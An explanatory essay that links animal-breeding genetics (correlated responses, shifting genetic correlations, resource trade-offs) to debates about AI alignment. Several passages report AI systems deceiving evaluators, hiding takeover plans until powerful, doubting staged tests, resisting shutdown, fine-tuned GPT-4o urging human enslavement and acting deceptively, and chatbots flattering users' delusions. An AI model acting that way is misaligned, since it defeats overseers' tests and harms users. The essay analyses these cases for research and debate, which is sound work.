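In the analysis that used DNA data, the genetic correlation between growth and prolificacy became more negative mainly because the genetic variance of growth shrank, while the genetic covariance between the traits stayed about the same. In terms of Δz = Gβ, a given amount of direct selection on growth would lower prolificacy by about as much as before but raise growth by less, so more prolificacy would be lost for each extra kilogram gained.

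The shrinking variance is largely due to the Bulmer effect. Parents selected for high breeding value resemble each other more than animals in the whole population do, so their offspring vary less. Selecting on two traits at once also makes those traits more negatively correlated among the chosen parents, because a pig can earn a high combined score by being very good at either growth or reproduction. Hidalgo and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that selection on several traits always shifts their genetic correlation in the undesirable direction, whereas selection on a single trait usually weakens its correlations with others. The pig data are good evidence that G can change within a decade, but they don't show a neglected trait collapsing, because the company selected for both growth and prolificacy and both improved. The data also suggest that adding a second trait to the index,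 the standard remedy for a bad correlated response, makes the remaining trade-off worse.

Hidalgo and colleagues report an Australian study of dairy cows in which the genetic correlation between milk yield and survival fell from 0.45 in 1993–1994 to −0.15 in 2009–2010. By Falconer's formula, selection for milk yield would have improved survival at the beginning of that period and reduced it at the end. A fixed G rules out such a reversal. Part of the change may come from management, since farmers decide which cows to cull and their reasons may have changed.

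A recent simulation is weaker evidence of the same process in an unselected trait than it seems, because it assumed that the correlation between the traits would worsen. In *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) selected simulated animals on a production trait for ten generations while ignoring a fitness trait, and fitness deteriorated. They had constructed the fitness trait by subtracting a multiple of the production trait, and this multiple grew as production improved. They needed the correlation to worsen so that they could test a method for estimating such changes. A fall in the heritability of production, however, was not built into the simulation. Heritability was initially 0.40 and fell from 0.35 to 0.30 over the generations analysed in the smaller population, through the Bulmer effect. This fall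 was much smaller than the one in the pigs.

Misztal and Gowane warn that, because of such changes, an index built on old estimates may let an important fitness trait decline, and that undoing the damage can take a long time because fitness traits have low heritability. They also doubt that the standard genetic model, in which the effects of genes add up, can explain correlations that change this fast. They suspect that animals are dividing their energy differently.

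### Competition for the same energy

*Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (Rauw, 2012) reviews the idea behind this suspicion. According to resource allocation theory, an animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses for growth or milk is unavailable for reproduction, repair or fighting disease. These other uses take a lot of energy. Each degree Celsius of fever raises an animal's energy production by 7 to 15 percent, and in one experiment an immune challenge raised the resting metabolic rate of house sparrows by 29 percent. Animals from a population bred for production may keep using resources for production and have too little left when they fall ill.

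Selection for milk could change its genetic correlation with health. Suppose a cow divides its energy intake between the two. If cows differ mainly in how much they can eat, those with large appetites have more energy for both, so milk yield and health are positively correlated. If all cows eat the same amount, any extra energy for milk is taken from health, and the correlation is −1. Selection for milk favours both large appetites and a large share of energy for milk. Once it has used up most of the differences in appetite, mainly the trade-off remains. Misztal and Lourenco likewise expect resource allocation to push genetic correlations towards −1. Richer feed can delay this by raising total energy intake, and the theory alone does not predict how fast the correlation will change in a particular herd.

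A model from AI research, published by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in 2020, has a similar structure. The philosopher Sven Neth describes and criticizes it in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The model represents the state of the world as a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value. People value all of them, but the proxy includes only some. Raising any attribute uses limited resources that all the attributes share. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing the proxy leaves every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value, because the optimizer could otherwise lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

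Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, in which true value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. The proxy is x alone. Maximizing it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the starting point was x = y = 3, where true value is 6, but a small gain if it was x = y = 2, where true value is 4. Minimizing the omitted attributes therefore does not always leave people worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and it excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes instead that proxy optimization eventually makes things worse than they are now if some omitted attribute is above its minimum and the loss from driving it there would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere.

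Fertility meets this condition, because a herd that cannot reproduce is worthless however much milk it gives. But selection on milk cannot drive fertility to zero, since infertile cows leave no daughters. Natural selection continues inside the breeding programme and limits the decline in fertility. It protects much less against changes that matter to the animal or the farmer but have little effect on the number of offspring, such as mild chronic pain.

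Breeders are also more constrained than the optimizer in the model, which can move resources freely between attributes. They can only combine genetic variants already in the population, and selection on milk does not act on genes that affect only fertility. Breeding can therefore stop well short of the theorem's extreme outcome.

As a cautious remedy, Neth considers optimizing a proxy only until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. Dairy breeders did roughly this when they added fertility to their indexes. The remedy depends on noticing the decline early.

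### Selection as gradient ascent

Breeding theory also has a formal connection to the way neural networks learn. If traits follow a multivariate normal distribution, and an animal's fitness does not depend on which other types are common, the selection gradient β is the gradient of the logarithm of mean fitness, written ∇ln W̄. It points in the direction in which mean fitness rises fastest. The response to selection is then

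Δz = G ∇ln W̄

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, θ, by Δθ = −η∇L, where L is the measured error and η is a small step size. Both equations describe a step along a local slope, uphill in fitness or downhill in error. In evolution, the G matrix replaces η, lengthening the step in directions with high genetic variance and bending it towards correlated traits. The biologist Steven Frank connected selection and learning algorithms in 2025 work on the Price equation, a general formula for how selection and transmission change a trait's average.

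The two equations differ in a way that matters for side effects. Fertility in the illustrative herd fell even though its selection gradient was zero, because G linked it to milk. Under plain gradient descent, a parameter with a gradient of zero does not move. The counterpart of a correlated response appears in the network's behaviour, which depends on many parameters at once. Let z now list several measured behaviours, and let J be the table of how much each one changes with each parameter. If the error depends on the parameters only through these behaviours, then for a small step

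Δz ≈ −η JJᵀ ∇_z L

where ∇_z L is the gradient of the error with respect to the behaviours. This has the same form as the breeding equation, with ηJJᵀ in place of G. If the same parameters influence two behaviours, training on one will generally change the other, much as a gene with two effects does.

This algebra holds for any smooth model, so it cannot be used alone to work out which behaviours of a real network are linked, how strongly, or whether a side effect will be harmful. That would require measuring the entries of JJᵀ, which change as the network trains. The equation also describes a single network changing in small steps, with no population, parents or inheritance. Selection uses up the genetic variation it acts on, as the pigs show, whereas gradient descent has no stock of variation to exhaust. The formal link makes correlated side effects in training unsurprising, but it gives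 no reason to expect the numbers from farms to apply to networks.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies selection to AI more directly by simulating a population of models that reproduce according to their test scores. Each model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal, which affects the model's score, and a true value, which represents the belief's effect on the world. Eicher sets the correlation between the two, and selection acts only on the signal. A belief with a positive signal and a negative true value counts as deceptive, although nothing in the simulation tries to deceive anyone.

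In the simplest version, signals and values followed a joint normal distribution and models passed on exact copies of their beliefs. When the correlation was zero, the average true value ended at −0.028, which is indistinguishable from zero given the spread between runs. It rose steadily with the correlation and reached 0.398 when the correlation was 1, while the deceptive share fell from 34.7 percent to none. Test scores were nearly the same throughout, so they could not be used to tell which populations were better. Stronger selection made little difference to the final true value, which stayed between 0.174 and 0.227. These results agree with the linear theory, in which selecting on a proxy raises the true value if the two are positively correlated and has no effect if they are uncorrelated. However, without mutation the population soon runs out of variation, so this version was unlikely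 to show a late reversal.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same high average signal, 0.7, but their average true values were +0.7 and −0.7. The neutral cluster had low values of both. The test could remove neutral beliefs but could not separate benign ones from deceptive ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 30 percent of the initial beliefs, the final true value was about zero, and with larger shares it was negative. When the cluster supplied 10 percent, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8 percent of the final population. Comparing those two percentages overstates the growth, because the final figure also counts harmful beliefs with good signals from the other clusters, some of which were there at the start.

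In more elaborate versions, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when Eicher combined mutation, adaptive tests, and an evaluator whose signal became better correlated with true value over time.

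## How alignment writers argue from selective breeding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue from natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet people now use condoms and enjoy sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect training to leave AIs with preferences that developers neither wanted nor predicted. Besides making this comparison, they argue that some of these preferences would be hard to detect or correct, and that others would appear only after an AI had reflected on its goals or built further AIs.

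Critics reply that training is more like breeding, because a breeder chooses what to select for. But people draw opposite conclusions from breeding too. Optimists usually cite direct responses to selection, such as the tameness of dogs, while pessimists cite changes in traits that nobody wanted to change. Neither side uses Falconer's formula or measured genetic correlations.

### Breeding for friendliness

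In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He thought animal breeding was a better analogy and that it suggested a "much more tentative conclusion". He expected humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to stay friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme throughout, he thought it would plausibly fail only far beyond current human abilities. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also thinks people could breed animals that are somewhat smarter than humans and still friendly and docile.

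One argument for this view is that a breeder can look for failures in advance. Natural selection did nothing to keep people interested in reproduction once contraception arrived, but developers can train an AI on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour, or where the AI seems to be unobserved. Docility may also be an easier target than concern for a particular complicated goal.

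Quantitative genetics supports the modest version of Christiano's claim. Friendliness would be the selected trait, so R = h²S predicts progress in every generation as long as friendliness is heritable and the judges can recognize it. His restriction to the current human range is also sensible, because correlations measured in a population are most reliable within the measured range.

Breeding for intelligence and friendliness together would be harder than breeding for either alone. The kind of programme Christiano describes could improve both traits while the trade-off between them grew worse, as with the pigs selected for both growth and litter size.

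A second difficulty comes from Christiano's own post. He agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of capability, AIs with very different motivations would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. Friendly behaviour would then be poor evidence of friendly motives, a problem that does not arise with dogs. Similarly, a milk record is poor evidence of a cow's genes when most of the variation in yield comes from feed. Christiano is most optimistic about training in which the reward function gets smarter along with the AI. Such a reward function would play roughly the same role as the smart, friendly humans in his example.

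### Bulldogs, pugs and tigers

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Zack M. Davis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, quoted Christiano's argument and asked how MIRI answered it. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI staff member who endorses the book, replied, noting that the reply was a personal view that neither author had seen.

Sabien's main example was the tiger. Humans can easily see its bright orange coat against green leaves, but its prey are bad at telling orange from green. Selection by prey therefore produced camouflage that works on prey but left the coat conspicuous to anyone who sees colour differently. Sabien expects AI training to do the same, shaping the behaviours that developers test and leaving the others free to vary. Dog breeders start from a known animal whose traits vary in fairly predictable ways. Developers have no such starting point, so Sabien thinks an AI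 can depart from its developers' intentions in many more ways than a dog can depart from its breeder's.

Sabien later added that breeders could not get the bulldogs and pugs they wanted without breathing problems, which might be a better example. The breathing problems are a correlated response, although Sabien doesn't call them that. Breeders selected for flat faces, and a shorter skull leaves less room for the airways. No other argument in this debate comes as close to using correlated response as a warning about AI.

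The pug is a poor example of an unmonitored trait, however, because anyone can hear a pug struggling to breathe. Breeders kept selecting for flat faces despite this obvious side effect, so the main problem was how little they cared about breathing, which better records would not have changed. The claim that breeders *could not* have avoided the problem is also too strong, unless the genetic correlation between a flat face and narrow airways is close to 1. If it is lower, breeders could have kept some of the look by using a selection index that included breathing, though progress toward flat faces would have been slower.

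The tiger is a better example of the point about monitoring, but its coat is not a correlated response, because selection acted on colour itself. Orange was one of several colours that looked the same to the tiger's prey.

Sabien's claim about the number of dimensions needs another premise. An unmonitored behaviour changes only if it shares causes with something that training changes, and then it may improve or get worse. With thousands of such behaviours, some harmful changes are likely, and even one could be dangerous if it affected whether an AI accepts being shut down. How likely such a change is depends on correlations that Sabien does not estimate.

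### Whether training data constrain an AI more tightly

Davis answered that training gives developers much more control than breeding gives breeders, because developers can specify the output they want for billions of inputs. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, as language models do.

Davis makes the same argument at greater length in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist says that breeding "basically works", citing loyal dogs and meaty livestock, even though breeders can use only traits already present in the wild animal. He argues that developers can give as much guidance as they like, whereas natural selection gave very little, because it depended only on which genes spread, and many different drives could have spread them equally well. He adds that networks tend to learn simple functions, so training does not pick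 at random among the functions that fit the data.

The pessimist replies with cases where breeding went wrong. Selecting the best-laying hens in a coop favours bullies, the problem that motivated Muir's experiment. When experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. The optimist accepts both cases but says they would surprise only a breeder who hadn't thought carefully about what the selection rewards.

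In breeding terms, the optimist argues that developers can record far more traits than breeders can. Recording more traits does help, as dairy breeders found when they added fertility to their indexes. But records are useful only for the traits they cover, so a billion polite conversations provide little evidence about how an AI would behave if it controlled a company's bank accounts.

Sabien made a similar objection to Davis, saying that people should assume developers do not know which data to choose until someone shows that they do. Another participant added that a preference for simple functions does not make those functions safe. Davis did not claim that it does, and expects the danger to grow once AIs train other AIs on AI-generated data too quickly for people to check. Developers might then reward the wrong behaviour and get AIs that behave that way.

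Davis also cited evidence that training is more predictable than MIRI's descriptions suggest. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues showed that continuous paths of low error connect networks from separate training runs, and in 2022 Moschella and colleagues found that models trained on different data can learn compatible internal representations. If training is this regular, developers who measure a side effect in one model have some reason to expect it in the next, though they still have to measure it.

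### Training as dog breeding

In 2026 another LessWrong contributor argued that selective breeding is a better model of gradient descent than natural selection is. Breeders choose the environments in which they judge their animals, just as developers choose the training text and the tasks they reward. On this view, dogs adapted to the households and jobs that people gave them, and it is misleading to say that they evolved to maximize their genetic fitness. The contributor expects AIs likewise to learn behaviour suited to their training tasks, without developing a general desire for reward.

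The essayist finds the results fairly reassuring. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. A superintelligence with a dog's psychology might still be a disaster, because it could replace humans with owners it liked better. Breeders would have time to correct this if they raised intelligence gradually and kept selecting for good intentions.

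The essayist then argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding for two reasons. A breeder waits for chance to produce a useful variant, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response to the training examples. A language model can also describe in detail what people want from a companion, while a dog's genome contains no such concept. The essayist concedes that a model may understand its developers' intentions without acting on them, and that no analogy can replace experiments on real models.

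The essay cites the teacup dog, a miniature dog that would never have survived in the wild, as an example of a breeder's control. Pugs are also small dogs with an extreme shape that people wanted, but Sabien uses them as a warning about what came with the trait breeders selected. Breeders' success in selecting for size is very little evidence about the health of the resulting dog, so the essay's example does not answer Sabien's point. Tameness is better evidence for the essayist because, in an alignment analogy, it is close to what people care about.

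### When circumstances change

Another objection to the breeding analogy is that it leaves out what happens after training. Human desires for sweet food and sex worked well enough in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Technology then gave people many new ways to satisfy those desires without having children. Similarly, an AI that behaves well as a chat assistant may one day be able to seize power or build its own technology, and may then find better ways to get what it wants than cooperating with people.

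Critics who make this objection also doubt that anyone could test for such behaviour beforehand. They argue that gradually giving an AI more power would not reveal a plan to take over, because the AI would wait until it had enough power, as a disloyal general given one battalion would wait for the whole army. They also argue that a staged opportunity to take over would have to be convincing, and that an AI would doubt it, as a person would if told they had become emperor of the galaxy.

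Christiano's partial answer is that he sees no reason for developers to train an AI at a low level of intelligence and then release it at a high one, because they can continue training as its intelligence gradually increases. This addresses a jump in ability, but an AI's opportunities can also change suddenly while its abilities stay the same.

Breeders have a way of describing the problem. Good behaviour during training and good behaviour with real power can count as two correlated traits, X and Y, like growth on Falconer's two diets. If both have the same heritability and the same phenotypic variance, the formula for a correlated response reduces to

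CR_Y = r_A · R_X

where R_X is the improvement in training. With a correlation of 0.67, two thirds of the improvement would carry over. With a negative correlation, better behaviour in training would mean worse behaviour later. Falconer could estimate r_A because he reared mice on both diets. Nobody has records of AIs that really could take over, so for them r_A is unknown. The objection therefore gives a good reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't establish that the correlation is low.

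The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reach a similar position from the optimistic side. They respond to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems meets the minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance) and will therefore favour selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet these conditions, but they compare it to domestication, in which people with foresight can select for docility, obedience and a lack of aggression. Fierce market competition does not by itself reward selfish products, just as competition between breeders does not produce aggressive sheep.

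Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If superintelligent AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, natural selection would act on them directly, and they could become a grave danger. In Boudry and Friederich's sense of the word, AIs are domesticated only while people control their reproduction.

They also point out that breeding equations are of limited use for AI development because developers copy ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once, while breeders work with small variations passed from parents to offspring. A G matrix estimated from one generation of models might be useless for the next if the design changed.

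### Two arguments from chickens

Writers in this debate rarely discuss farm animals in detail. Yuxi Liu's *Evolution "failure mode"* (2019) does, but its point is about the future of humanity, and it does not discuss AI training. The post illustrates "The Mindless Outsourcers", a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which digital copies of human minds compete by handing over more and more of their mental functions to specialized modules, until nobody is left whose welfare matters.

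Liu compares this with chickens that lose whatever a farm can provide more cheaply. The full version on Liu's blog, *The Future of Human Evolution, The Modern Chicken Evolution*, describes two existing strains, featherless broilers that need less cooling in hot climates and blind chickens that tolerate crowding better. It also quotes proposals for headless or unconscious birds attached to machines, though no headless birds exist. In all these cases people want the missing part gone or find its absence convenient, whereas a broiler's weak legs are a side effect that costs the farmer money. Liu's post is therefore about choosing a bad goal and contains little about correlated response.

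*The Darwinian Honeymoon*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses broilers in a way closer to proxy optimization. Early domestication fed and protected chickens and hugely increased their numbers. Later, people bred broilers to grow so fast that their hearts, lungs and legs often fail, and kept hens in cages. The essayist concludes that two centuries of human progress are weak evidence of a good future, because an optimization process may at first benefit those it later harms. The essay suggests that this is an instance of Goodhart's law.

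*The Darwinian Honeymoon* takes its facts about chickens from an AI model, so the farm studies are a better source for them. Selection explains only some of the harms it lists, and most come from housing and slaughter. The essay attributes the decline in the birds' welfare to antibiotics, vaccines and synthetic vitamin D, which removed farmers' reasons for keeping birds outdoors in small flocks. A change in what the optimizer could do caused this reversal, and Δz = Gβ with a fixed G does not describe it. One reader objected to the essay's claim that "the world optimized itself", pointing out that people had optimized for the volume and taste of meat and generally ignored the birds' welfare.

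### Side effects that researchers have measured

Training can leave unwanted behaviour outside the range that developers test, as it does in image classifiers. A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can give a nonsensical answer to an image constructed to fool it. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues showed that this is often because the classifier relies on features that help to predict the label but that people find counterintuitive. Whether the answer seems nonsensical therefore depends on the observer, as the visibility of a tiger's coat does. Developers can reduce the problem by including such images in training, and *The Standard Analogy* notes that the images needed to fool the improved classifiers also affect human perception. Measuring a neglected trait and selecting on it helped in this case, as it did with fertility in cows.

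Experiments on language models provide evidence that training on one behaviour can change another. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code that did not warn the user about the flaws. The model then also behaved badly on tasks unrelated to programming. It argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues also ran the experiment on openly available models and varied the training data.

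The experiment's most informative control kept the insecure code but gave a harmless reason for it, such as a lesson on computer security, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The reason was part of the training data, and it changed the side effect. Breeding has no obvious counterpart, since selecting heavy chickens affects their legs in the same way whether the breeder wants meat or a prize at a poultry show.

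The breeding equation can fit the result if "insecure code that the user asked for" and "insecure code passed off as safe" count as separate traits, with different correlations to malicious behaviour. But this description comes after the fact, because nobody had measured those correlations beforehand. Betley and colleagues list how to predict such effects as an open question, and they do not compare their result to selective breeding.

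The experiment gives some support to both sides. The added training data concerned only code, yet the model's behaviour changed on unrelated subjects, as Sabien's argument would predict. The result also weakens Davis's case for control through data, at least where the data are narrow. On the other hand, training on one bad behaviour produced others, so the traits moved together. If good behaviours are linked in the same way, training on some of them could improve others that nobody recorded. The dairy breeder has the opposite problem, because the trait people want brings a harm with it.

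A chatbot that endorses a distressed user's delusions is a closer match to the dairy case. The 2026 essayist attributes this behavior to training models to be enjoyable to talk to, which developers have good commercial reasons to do. The essay gives no figures for how much of the harm comes from that training, so the size of this correlated response is unknown.
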